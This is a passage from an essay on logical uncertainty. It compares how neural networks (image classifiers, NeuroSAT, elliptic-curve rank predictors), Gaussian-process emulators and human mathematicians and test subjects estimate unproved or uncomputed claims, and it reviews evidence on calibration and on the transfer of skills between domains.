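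An object recogniser's uncertainty about a label can be empirical, because the picture may not determine the label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. One photograph drew votes for cat, dog and bird. Someone with unlimited computing power and only that photograph could still be unsure what stood in front of the camera, and would need a second photograph to find out.

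### The exact answer and the network's answer

Now suppose a reasoner has a complete model of how photographs come about, including which animals are common, how they stand, how light falls on them and how the camera blurs them. For every possible scene, the model gives the probability of the scene and the probability that it would produce exactly these pixels. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a cat is

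(sum of P(scene) × P(pixels given scene) over scenes with a cat) / (the same sum over all scenes)

This fraction has a single value, although no computer could ever finish adding up the scenes. "On this model, the picture is 70% likely to show a cat" is therefore a mathematical claim, and a reasoner who hasn't done the sum faces logical uncertainty about it. In an essay for MIRI, Soares describes deep learning as a tool for problems like this, where people knew a brute-force solution but lacked the computing power to run it.

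Suppose the exact probability is 0.70 and the network gives 0.92. The uncertainty that remains at 0.70 is empirical, because no amount of computation would remove it. The difference of 0.22 is the network's error.

Part of the gap may be empirical rather than logical. The network isn't given a complete model of photographs, so it has to learn from a limited set of examples, which may not show how common such cats are. Suppose a reasoner with unlimited computing power, but only the same training pictures, would answer 0.75. Then 0.05 of the gap comes from missing data and is empirical, while the other 0.17 comes from imperfect calculation. Researchers can sometimes estimate the whole gap, but they can't split it like this for a real photograph, because that would require the calculation that was too large to carry out.

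### Does the network represent the gap?

A single probability can't separate logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the world. Suppose a network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.70 for each of two pictures. One is badly blurred, and 0.70 is the correct probability given its pixels. The other is a sharp photograph of a cat seen through a fishbowl, and the correct probability is 0.99. More reasoning could improve only the second estimate, but a program that reads just the softmax output can't tell the two cases apart.

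Like KataGo, some vision networks have a separate output that estimates their own error. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven networks that reconstruct the shape of a scene from pictures and attach a confidence to every pixel. In all seven, the pixels with higher confidence within an image generally had smaller errors. But the networks were overconfident wherever the researchers could check, and most overconfident where their confidence was highest. When the researchers trained a confidence output as far as the training penalty allowed, it was calibrated on its training pictures but overconfident on new ones.

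So a vision network can represent something about how wrong it is, but it represents only its total error, which combines error from what the pictures don't determine with error from what the network failed to work out.

The second obstacle is that a standard classifier runs through its layers once and stops, so giving it more time changes nothing. It fails the test of revision by computation for the same reason as the two-line prime program. Some classifiers partly avoid this by having exits at several depths. They stop at the first exit for an easy picture and run more layers when the top probability is low. This directs more computation to hard images, but a low top probability doesn't show whether more computation would help. The blurred animal goes through to the last layer as readily as the cat in the fishbowl, even though the extra layers can't make it any sharper.

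### How good are the probabilities?

Researchers usually summarise a classifier's calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the test pictures into bins by the probability of the top label, then compare each bin's average confidence with the fraction of its pictures that the network got right:

error = sum over bins of (share of pictures in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

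Suppose a network labels 100 pictures. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and it gets 54 right, which is 90%. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.60 and it gets 28 right, which is 70%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%. This figure combines overconfidence on the first group with underconfidence on the second, without distinguishing them. *V-ECE* (2026) describes a way to report the two separately, which here would give 3% overconfidence and 4% underconfidence.

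In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were much more overconfident than older ones. They also proposed temperature scaling, a correction that takes little computation. It divides all the scores by one number T before the softmax. Dividing the scores in the cat example by 2.1 lowers the 0.92 to 0.70. But the same T applies to every picture, so a value that corrects the confidence for this picture may make it less accurate for another.

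Object recognisers are no longer all overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three recent designs on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, and found all of them underconfident. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured an older design, ResNet-50, on the small photographs that Tao and colleagues used. Dogah used different pictures and formed the bins differently, so the ResNet-50 figures aren't directly comparable with those in the other two rows.

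| Network | Study | Error before scaling | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, a recent design | Hekler and colleagues | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Vision Transformer, an earlier design | Hekler and colleagues | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50, an older design | Dogah | 3.6% | 2.0% |

ConvNeXt was also the more accurate of the two networks on ImageNet, at 86.2% against 81.8%, but its probabilities were no better. Temperature scaling, which is meant to correct such probabilities, can make them worse when the pictures are severely corrupted. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, it raised the calibration error of one of the recent networks by up to 3.4 percentage points.

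As with chess engines, it matters which claim the probabilities are about. Temperature scaling normally uses the label that most people chose and ignores the minority's votes. Tao and colleagues showed the effect with artificial "pictures", which were points in three clusters. Points in the middle cluster belonged to one class with probability 0.70 and to another with probability 0.30, so majority labels put them all in the first class. Scaling then gave a T of 0.62, which raises confidence. The error measured against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the error against labels drawn at the true rates rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

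On the real photographs, the ResNet-50 had an error of 5.0% against labels drawn from the human votes. Scaling with majority labels reduced the error only to 4.3%, while scaling with the vote shares reduced it to 1.5%. Scaling with one randomly chosen person's label per picture worked just as well as using the full set of votes.

Low calibration error doesn't mean that the gap is small for each picture. Suppose a network outputs 0.80 for two equally large groups of pictures, and the exact answers are 0.70 for one group and 0.90 for the other. The network is perfectly calibrated, yet wrong by 0.10 about every picture. Tao and colleagues found something similar with the photographs when they measured the squared distance between the network's probabilities and the vote shares for each picture, where a perfect match scores 0. Switching from majority labels to vote shares cut the calibration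 error by about two thirds, but it cut this distance only from 0.112 to 0.110, so most of the disagreement remained. The vote shares are themselves a stand-in for the exact answer, since 70% of people voting "cat" doesn't mean that 70% of such pictures show cats.

### The same technique aimed at a logical question

This method of training can also use labels that aren't about the world. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT to classify logical formulas, instead of photographs, as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each of its variables makes the whole formula true. For example, "(p or q) and (not p)" is satisfiable, because it is true when p is false and q is true. Adding "and (not q)" makes it unsatisfiable. For a formula with 40 variables, there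 are about a trillion possible choices.

Each training example was a formula with a single label, satisfiable or unsatisfiable. To stop the network from relying on crude statistics, the researchers made the formulas in pairs. They added random clauses (the bracketed parts) until a formula became unsatisfiable, then changed one symbol in the last clause to make a satisfiable version. The two formulas differed in one place out of about a thousand.

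In each round of NeuroSAT's computation, the parts of the network that represent clauses receive messages from the parts that represent their variables, then send messages back. After 26 rounds, the network computes a score, or "vote", for each variable and its negation, and the average vote gives the probability that the formula is satisfiable. NeuroSAT classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas correctly, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones.

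For the first several rounds, almost all the network's votes are for "unsatisfiable", with low confidence. If it then finds a solution, the votes switch within a few rounds to "satisfiable", with very high confidence. The researchers could read a working solution out of the network for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. The difference in confidence is sensible, because on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of formula, the network's accuracies on the two kinds imply that "unsatisfiable" is right about 78% of the time and "satisfiable" about 95%.

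NeuroSAT also solves more formulas when it runs for more rounds. On formulas with 200 variables, five times as many as in the largest training formulas, it solved under 10% of the satisfiable ones in 26 rounds and 25% in four times as many rounds. The formulas hadn't changed, so a system trained as a classifier was revising its answers through computation alone.

NeuroSAT gives only a crude graded estimate, though. Until it finds a solution, its output is much the same for all unsolved formulas, with low confidence, and Selsam and colleagues doubt that it provides any useful information at that stage. They mention that a different version, trained to predict whether each variable could be true in some solution, made reasonable predictions after only a few rounds, with mistakes in both directions. That is closer to what a person does with a half-finished problem.

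NeuroSAT is not a good solver by ordinary standards. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, trained a stronger version that learns without the labels. It solved 84% of the solvable formulas with three variables per clause and 48% of those with four, while a classical search method solved over 99% and 95%. The classical method settles more logical questions than NeuroSAT, but it tracks only how many clauses its current guess violates, so it gives no probability for the questions it fails to settle.

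### Learned guesses about mathematics

Number theory provides a test even closer to object recognition. An equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 5 defines an elliptic curve, and the curve's rank measures how plentiful the solutions are in which x and y are both fractions. There are infinitely many such solutions if the rank is above 0, and finitely many otherwise. The equation determines the rank, but calculating the rank can be very hard.

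*Murmurations, Mestre–Nagao sums, and Convolutional Neural Networks for elliptic curves* (Bieri, Costa and colleagues, 2026) uses a convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers, with a softmax step over the possible ranks. Instead of pixels, the network received one number for each of the 1,229 primes below 10,000. Each number comes from counting the curve's solutions in clock arithmetic, on a clock with that prime number of hours. The network was trained to predict the "analytic rank", which mathematicians expect always to equal the rank. It correctly classified 99.8% of new curves in the simplest group and 98.3% in the most complex. Always guessing the most common rank would have been right about half the time.

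A finite list of counts can fit curves of different ranks, so a little of the network's uncertainty could be about which curve it was given. But lack of information isn't the main problem. When Bieri and colleagues gave the network counts for many more primes, its accuracy in the most complex group fell from 98.3% to 96.6%. A perfect reasoner could have ignored the extra numbers, so the loss must come from how the network learns and calculates.

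Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, examined a small network that tells rank 0 from rank 1 with about 99% accuracy. The most informative unit weighted the primes almost exactly as a known rule of thumb does. That rule adds up the counts with a weight of (log p)/p for each prime p, and after rescaling, the total tends to lie near ½ for rank 0 and −½ for rank 1. In training, the network had learned a method that mathematicians use to guess the rank without proving it.

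High accuracy can be misleading in this field. *Learning Euler Factors of Elliptic Curves* (2025) reports surprisingly good results on a related task, predicting one count from the others. But Konda describes later work showing that much of the success at this task came from families of curves whose counts match except for their signs. A program that looked up another curve in the same family did better than the networks. Konda checked for the same problem when predicting rank. Accuracy was still 98.9% on curves with no family member in the training data, and a lookup program did no better than a coin toss.

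The Möbius function is a case where the technique fails. It assigns 0 to a number with a repeated prime factor, such as 12. Otherwise it assigns 1 if the number of prime factors is even, as for 35, and −1 if it is odd, as for 30. In *Studying number theory with deep learning* (2025), small networks learned to identify many of the zeros but guessed randomly between 1 and −1. A program that identified every zero and guessed randomly on the rest would be right about 70% of the time, which could be mistaken for knowledge of the whole function. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) proves that for some kinds of network and training, the number of examples needed to do better than guessing grows impractically fast.

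A network that outputs 0.5 for each sign is still handling the question properly. Its situation is like that of a person asked for the googolth digit of pi, except that the person knows how the digit could be calculated.

### Tools built to be unsure of a calculation

Engineers and scientists also build narrow tools specifically to handle uncertainty about calculations. A climate or aircraft simulation may take days to run, even though its program and inputs already determine the output. An emulator is a fast statistical model that predicts this output. A common kind uses a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs and gives each untried input a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible outputs.

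Suppose an engineer is looking for the wing shape with the most lift. Before running anything, the emulator expects a lift of 10 for every shape, with a standard deviation of 2. The first run gives 13. For a similar wing, whose lift has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, the estimate becomes

10 + 0.8 × (13 − 10) = 12.4

and the standard deviation shrinks to 2 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.2. For a less similar wing with a correlation of 0.3, the estimate is 10.9 and the standard deviation 1.9. For the wing already tried, the standard deviation is 0. Each credence moves as far as the finished calculation warrants, and the emulator becomes certain only where the simulation has actually run.

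The engineer can also use the emulator to choose the next run. The engineer already has a wing with a lift of 13, so a new run is useful only if it beats that. If a worse result counts as no gain, the average gain is 0.24 for the similar wing and 0.13 for the other, so the engineer should run the similar wing first. These averages are the value of computation for each run, before subtracting its cost. Participants in *Applications of logical uncertainty* point to the statistician Tony O'Hagan's work on emulators, and to a method by Jones, Schonlau and Welch for optimising functions that are expensive to evaluate.

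Probabilistic numerics applies the same idea to routine calculations, such as finding the area under a curve. An ordinary program evaluates the curve at some points and returns an estimate of the area. A probabilistic program also returns a standard deviation, which describes how far the exact area might be from the estimate. Under one simple assumption about how jagged the curve is, the best estimate is the area under straight lines joining the points, and doubling the number of points halves the standard deviation.

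These tools depend heavily on their assumptions. If a wing suddenly stalls at some angle, an emulator built to assume smooth changes in lift will give wrong predictions with high confidence near that angle. But they pass most of the six tests within their field, even though an emulator for one wing simulation is very narrow software.

### Changing the question without changing the network

An ordinary image classifier could be trained on photographs of printed numbers labelled "prime" or "not prime". If the print is sharp, the picture determines the label, and any uncertainty left for someone who can read the number is logical. If a smudge covers the last digit, some of the uncertainty is empirical. The kind of uncertainty depends on how the question relates to the picture. The network's layers, softmax formula and training procedure are the same for both kinds.

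Object recognisers largely don't treat logical claims as uncertain, mainly because people use them to identify things like cats and buses. The one logical question that always arises is what the exact probability of a label is, and they output a single estimate of it.

A system's design affects what it can do after its first guess. The elliptic-curve network answers a logical question very accurately, but like a cat detector, it can't reconsider its answer. NeuroSAT can keep working on a problem, and an emulator can also choose the calculation most worth doing next. All of these systems are narrow, so generality doesn't explain these differences.

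## Do people treat logical claims as uncertain, and does the skill carry across domains?

People constantly estimate whether unproved claims are true. Mathematicians do it as part of their job, because they need some idea of whether a conjecture is true before spending three years on it. I. J. Good regarded such judgments as dynamic probabilities. Chess engines and emulators make similar estimates, but each for only one kind of claim. The argument for a divide between narrow AI systems and general intelligence therefore depends on how good people's estimates are, and on whether skill at estimating in one subject helps in another.

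### Pólya's patterns of plausible inference

George Pólya, a Hungarian mathematician, described how mathematicians make such estimates in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). According to his "fundamental inductive pattern", if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. As a deduction this would be a fallacy, because B could be true for some other reason. As a rule about credences, it follows from Bayes's rule. Since A implies B, the probability of B given A is 1, so

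P(A given B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.3 in a conjecture A, which implies B. If her credence in B was 0.5, learning that B is true raises her credence in A to 0.6. If her credence in B was already 0.9, learning this raises her credence in A only to 0.33. Pólya also listed the pattern that a surprising consequence supports a conjecture more than an expected one does.

Mazur (2012), in *Why is it plausible?*, discusses an example that Pólya took from Leonhard Euler. Euler conjectured that every number of the form 8n + 3 is a square plus twice a prime, counting 1 as a prime. For example, 11 = 1² + 2 × 5, 19 = 3² + 2 × 5 and 27 = 1² + 2 × 13. The conjecture interested him because it implies that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), which he already believed. The implication takes four steps:

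1. Suppose 8n + 3 = x² + 2p. Since 8n + 3 is odd, x is odd, and every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. So 2p leaves a remainder of 2, which means that p is one more than a multiple of 4.
2. Every prime of that kind is the sum of two squares, a² + b², and so 2p = (a + b)² + (a − b)².
3. Both of these squares are odd, so 8n + 3 is the sum of three odd squares.
4. Every odd square is 8 times a triangular number, plus 1. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 8 leaves n as the sum of three triangular numbers.

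For n = 4, the conjecture gives 35 = 5² + 2 × 5. This becomes 35 = 5² + 3² + 1², and so 4 = 3 + 1 + 0.

Euler's reasoning doesn't quite fit the pattern, in which a mathematician knows that A implies B and then learns that B is true. Euler already believed B, and then learned that A implies it. Mazur calls this train of thought strange and asks why it made the conjecture seem more plausible. Garber's account of Einstein and the orbit of Mercury suggests an answer, because there too the evidence was already known and Einstein learned that his theory entailed it.

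In *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau raise an objection to the pattern itself. Suppose the trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays, and they are running every 15 minutes today. This is no evidence that today is Monday if they run that often every day. Wagenmakers and Gronau wonder whether such irrelevant consequences ever occur in mathematics, and found none in the few conjectures they tried.

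In classical logic, a theorem follows from any statement. If a consequence B of a conjecture is a theorem, it therefore also follows from the conjecture's negation, and in that sense it is irrelevant as evidence for the conjecture. A logically omniscient reasoner would already be certain of B and would learn nothing by checking it. Pólya's pattern, in which verifying B makes the conjecture more credible, is only useful to someone who was unsure of B, so a mathematician who relies on it must be reasoning under logical uncertainty.

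Corfield (2001) argues that we cannot understand how mathematicians reason if we assume, as many Bayesians do, that a person should be equally confident of any two logically equivalent sentences. Mathematicians often make progress by restating a problem in a form that is easier to judge, which would be pointless for someone who had already recognised the two forms as equivalent.

Mathematicians also rely on analogy. *Theory Building in Geometry Education* (2021) mentions Pólya's favourite case, in which Euler found the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. Euler treated sin(x)/x as if it were a polynomial. A polynomial that equals 1 at x = 0 is a product of factors determined by its roots, and the roots of sin(x)/x are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. That suggests

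sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives an x² coefficient of −1/π² times the sum Euler wanted. The known series for sin(x)/x has −1/6 in that place, so the sum should be π²/6, or about 1.644934. Euler had no proof that an infinite product could be handled this way. But he had already calculated the sum to several decimal places by another method, and the figures agreed, so he had good reason to be confident of the answer before he could prove it.

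### False conjectures with strong evidence

In *Is it plausible?*, another version of the same lecture notes, Mazur (2012) warns that such evidence can mislead. One of the best examples is Pólya's own 1919 conjecture that for any number N above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to N have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. When N is 10, exactly half do: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd number, while 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 have an even number.

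The conjecture holds for more than 900 million cases before it first fails at N = 906,150,257. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it must fail somewhere, and R. Sherman Lehman found a specific counterexample in 1960.

Those 900 million checks were much weaker evidence than they seem. Each time N goes up by one, the odd group's lead over the even group changes by exactly one, so if the odd group leads by 5,000, the next 5,000 checks can't fail. By Pólya's formula, a check that was certain to succeed adds nothing to the conjecture's credibility.

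Number theorists had begun to doubt the conjecture before anyone found an exception. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that it would require special relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, numbers closely connected with the primes. Nobody had any reason to expect such relations. A claim can't be more probable than something it implies, so an implausible consequence should make people less confident in the conjecture.

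Ingham's argument also applied to the Mertens conjecture, which concerns the Möbius function that small neural networks failed to learn in the previous section. The conjecture states that the sum of the function's values from 1 to N always stays between −√N and √N. People have checked this for every N up to 10¹⁶. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false in 1985, but nobody has found an N where it fails. There was a simple reason to doubt this conjecture too, because if the values of 1 and −1 came from coin tosses, the total would pass √N again and again.

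### What researchers think about P and NP

There is more evidence about researchers' opinions on whether P equals NP than on any other single unproved claim. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution to a "yes" case in a reasonable time. Satisfiability, NeuroSAT's problem, is in NP because a computer can quickly check whether a particular choice of true and false values makes the formula true. If P equals NP, a computer can also quickly tell whether such a choice exists.

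Gasarch reported his third poll on this question in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* in 2019. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who didn't choose a side.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 | 88% |

Among people who chose a side, the share barely changed, although *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, cites the overall rise from 61% to 88% as a sign of growing confidence. The main change was that 22 people answered "don't know" in 2002 and hardly anyone did in 2012. In 2019 Gasarch's web form offered only "yes" and "no", so the complete disappearance of other answers may be weak evidence about opinion.

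The percentage of respondents who choose an answer doesn't measure how confident they are in it. If everyone were 60% sure that P differs from NP, all of them would vote that way. Gasarch reports that 99% of the respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others, but even respondents in the 99% could have a lot of doubt.

The comments show more about how confident people were. Lance Fortnow compared people who think P equals NP to people who think Elvis is alive. Dmytro Taranovsky also voted for P ≠ NP, but thought there was substantial uncertainty. András Salamon voted the same way, and tries to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if P equalled NP. He is using his uncertainty to decide what to think about, which is the hardest of the six tests for many programs to pass.

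Gasarch also asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three respected researchers arriving at 3 a.m. to announce that someone had settled the question, then leaving without giving the answer. A sudden solution might favour P = NP, because one clever algorithm would be enough to prove it, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP seems a long way off. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in P ≠ NP (odds of 19 to 1) and thinks a sudden solution is 30 times as likely if P = NP. After the announcement, their odds should become 19 to 30, so they should now consider P = NP more likely.

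Only 17 of the 89 who answered switched, which surprised Gasarch, who would have switched himself. Several respondents pointed out that the three researchers he named all believe P ≠ NP. Fortnow said he would expect a proof of P ≠ NP from them, but that three experts on algorithms "might be a different story". These respondents used facts about people as evidence for a logical claim.

A new theorem can also change opinions about a question it doesn't settle. László Babai found a method for telling whether two networks have the same structure, and it is nearly fast enough to put the problem in P. Fred Green told Gasarch that this result had made him think a proof of membership in P might come soon. But Gasarch notes that Babai and others have said current techniques can't go further, so the result could also mark the limit. Garber saw this gap in Good's rule, which doesn't determine which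 way a discovery should move a credence.

The polls also include a small test of coherence, because P = NP would settle five of the other questions. If P = NP, a tower of problem classes called the polynomial hierarchy collapses, satisfiability has small circuits, every problem in both NP and its mirror-image class co-NP is in P, and there are fast methods for factoring and for comparing networks. Respondents who believed P = NP gave 47 answers to these questions. Five of the answers (about 11%) contradicted that belief, though they could have come from as few as two people. Gasarch thinks the people who gave them were confused.

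Most respondents believed P ≠ NP. Their yes-or-no answers give limited evidence of whether their beliefs were coherent, but many commented that they were far less sure that satisfiability has no small circuits than that P ≠ NP. This ordering is coherent because the claim about circuits implies P ≠ NP, so it can't be the more probable of the two.

### How accurate is people's confidence?

To test whether people are calibrated, researchers need many questions with known answers rather than a single open question. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave 45 Cornell students 20 logic questions from a guide to the law-school entrance exam, then asked how many they had got right. The students' average estimate was about 13, which matched their average score.

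The students' confidence was roughly right on average, but many misjudged their own scores, some by a lot. The lowest-scoring quarter got 9.6 right on average but thought they had got 14.2. Some of this gap is a statistical effect, because picking the lowest scorers selects people who were unlucky as well as people who were bad at logic, just as minimax tends to pick moves whose scores are too high. But the gap seems too large for this to explain all of it.

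People can also be very confident of a wrong answer to a simple sum. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In 2013 Wim De Neys and colleagues gave students this kind of problem and an easier version without the tempting wrong answer. Only about a fifth solved the hard version. Those who got it wrong were more than 80% confident on average, compared with nearly 100% on the easy version. They were far too confident, but their lower confidence on the hard version suggests they had picked up on something about the problem that they hadn't put into words.

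People's estimates also conflict with simple logical relations. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of students to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 in five seconds, and another group to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512. Both products equal 40,320. They proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then guess upwards, but not far enough.

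This resembles the test of Leela on rotated boards, in which the same question also appeared in two forms. Leela's evaluations differed by more than an eighth of their range in 0.6% of cases, while the students' typical estimates for the two orders differed by a factor of more than four. The comparison is rough, because each student saw only one order and had five seconds to answer. With a minute and a pencil, nearly all of them would have reached 40,320, much as Leela's inconsistencies shrink with more search. A student who saw both products could also notice, without calculating either, that they must be equal.

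People don't always notice even an obvious logical relation. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although the question about Linda is empirical, the second option can't be more probable, because it logically implies the first. Still, 85% chose it. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, but this is unlikely to explain all of the 85%.

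If handling logical uncertainty required strict coherence, neither engines nor most people would qualify. However, psychologists choose their test problems because people get them wrong, much as puzzle composers look for positions that engines misjudge. A fairer comparison would test people and engines on the same random tablebase positions, where the engines would almost certainly do better.

### Practice in one subject, tests in another

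People might still have a single skill for judging unsettled claims, even if they don't use it very well. The evidence comes from more than a century of research on whether skills transfer between domains, most of which measures performance rather than credences.

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of paper rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. Their improvement on different shapes of the same size was 44% as large as on the trained rectangles, and on larger rectangles it was 30% as large. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only to the extent that the two tasks share elements.

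This theory needs an account of what the elements are. In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, Singley and Anderson (1989) propose that they are production rules, which specify what to do in a given situation. Someone learning a second text editor benefits from the rules it shares with the first. On this account, a skill can carry over to a task that looks very different if the task uses the same rules.

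Chess expertise is very specific. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master could put about 16 pieces back correctly from memory, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three managed only three or four. The master's advantage came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, not from a better memory in general. Later experiments found that masters have a small advantage on random positions too, because even a random board contains a few familiar patterns.

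People can also fail to use a method they have just learned. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. About 10% thought of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Other participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. About 30% of them solved the medical problem. When the experimenters suggested that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%.

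So nearly half of the readers understood the method well enough to use it but didn't see that it applied. In *Using instruction checks to measure source understanding in analogical transfer*, Ross and Ormerod (2024) note that laboratory studies still don't reliably find this kind of transfer when people have to notice the similarity themselves.

### Chess lessons and school mathematics

Researchers have tested transfer from chess directly, because many schools teach the game in the hope that it will improve children's mathematics. *Beyond the 64 Squares* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies with 5,221 participants. Children who took chess lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on academic and cognitive tests than children who didn't, which puts the average chess pupil above about 63% of the comparison group. ChessBase's *Chess instruction in schools*, an article about the review,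 points out that half of all educational interventions have an effect of at least 0.40.

Even an effect size of 0.34 is probably too high. Almost none of the studies had an active control group, in which children do some other new and enjoyable activity. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the children improved because of chess or because of the novelty, the attention and their teachers' expectations. *Does far transfer exist?* reviews studies of chess, music and memory training, and reports that better-designed studies tend to find smaller effects.

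*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) describes two experiments with active control groups. In the larger one, 53 Italian schoolchildren had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had 25 hours of draughts and 98 had ordinary lessons only. All took a six-question mathematics test before and after. The average scores on the second test, adjusted for first-test score and age, were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for draughts and 1.83 for ordinary lessons. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

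The children also filled in a questionnaire about how they monitor their own thinking while doing mathematics. This monitoring is closer to logical uncertainty than a test score is, because it involves noticing that you might be wrong. The three groups didn't differ on this either, although children's reports of their thinking may not reflect how accurate their confidence is.

The second experiment had only 52 pupils and showed no clear benefit from chess or Go. A British trial compared 1,965 children who had a year of chess lessons with 1,900 who didn't, and found no difference in their exam results a year later.

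The teaching method may matter, though, both across subjects and within one. Blanch (2022), a critical review of this research, mentions a study in which chess lessons helped children with mathematics only if the lessons included general methods for solving chess problems. *Grounding mathematics in an integrated conceptual structure, part I* reports experiments in which students who learned trigonometric rules as parts of one connected structure improved on problems the lesson hadn't covered. These results fit the theory of shared elements, since each lesson taught something that students could use on the new problems.

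### New rules for the same kind of puzzle

Gabriel and Mushtaq (2026), in *No Evidence of Transfer of Learning Between Problem-Solving Tasks*, looked for transfer between nearly identical puzzles. A participant saw a string of symbols, a goal string and five rules for replacing one group of symbols with another, and had 75 seconds to turn the first string into the goal string. The two sets of puzzles looked the same on screen but used different rules.

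The 56 participants whose results counted trained on one set of puzzles for four days, in six blocks of 12 puzzles. They also did one block from the other set before the training and one after it. The median improvement in the share of puzzles solved was 38 percentage points between the first and last training blocks, and 8 points on the other set.

Those 8 points may not be transfer, because the first block from the other set also gave participants practice. They improved by 8 points between their first and second training blocks too, so one block of practice is enough to explain the gain. The study was small, and a modest amount of transfer could have gone undetected. Participants did speed up faster on the other set, by about 1.5% per puzzle versus 0.7% in training, perhaps because they were getting used to the general format.

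Gabriel and Mushtaq designed the puzzles so that one kind of learning could transfer. They wrote a formula that estimates the probability that a string can be turned into its goal, using 13 simple features such as the lengths of the two strings and the number of matching symbols. This is a logical claim because the rules determine whether the string can be turned into the goal. When they fitted the formula to one set of rules, it correctly classified 81.5% of unseen strings under those rules and 81.4% under the other rules, compared with 50% for guessing.

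The formula, a very narrow program, estimated a logical claim (whether a string was solvable) almost as well under new rules, while people got no clear benefit from their training. Its task was easier than the participants' because it didn't have to find the moves. The participants may also have learned to judge solvability but failed to use that skill. Still, the result counts against the idea that this kind of transfer requires general intelligence.

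### Training people to be calibrated

Calibration is a better candidate for a general skill than chess or puzzle-solving, because a person who says "90% sure" too often could make the same correction in any subject. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tried to teach calibration. In each of 11 sessions, participants gave probabilities for 200 general-knowledge answers and then received detailed feedback. They improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback.

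The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. The questions were mainly about the world, so the experiments don't show whether someone trained on history questions would become better calibrated about arithmetic. They suggest that people can learn part of calibration quickly and use it elsewhere, perhaps by learning to avoid extreme probabilities. Avoiding extremes would improve their calibration in any subject where they are overconfident, but worsen it where they are underconfident.

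### Two things called transfer

The experiments mostly test whether people can carry a trained skill into a new domain. People can plainly form some estimate about an unfamiliar claim, which is a different ability. In Gabriel and Mushtaq's statistical model, the chance of solving a first puzzle from either set was between 10% and 22%, after only a short tutorial with different rules. That range is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded anyone who solved no puzzles in a session, but a chess engine couldn't have attempted the puzzles at all.

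The weak results on transfer don't refute the claim that general intelligence can treat logical claims as uncertain in any domain, because that requires only the ability to form an estimate. The stronger claim, that people have one skill for handling logical uncertainty and apply it across subjects, requires trained skill to transfer, and the evidence for such transfer is poor.

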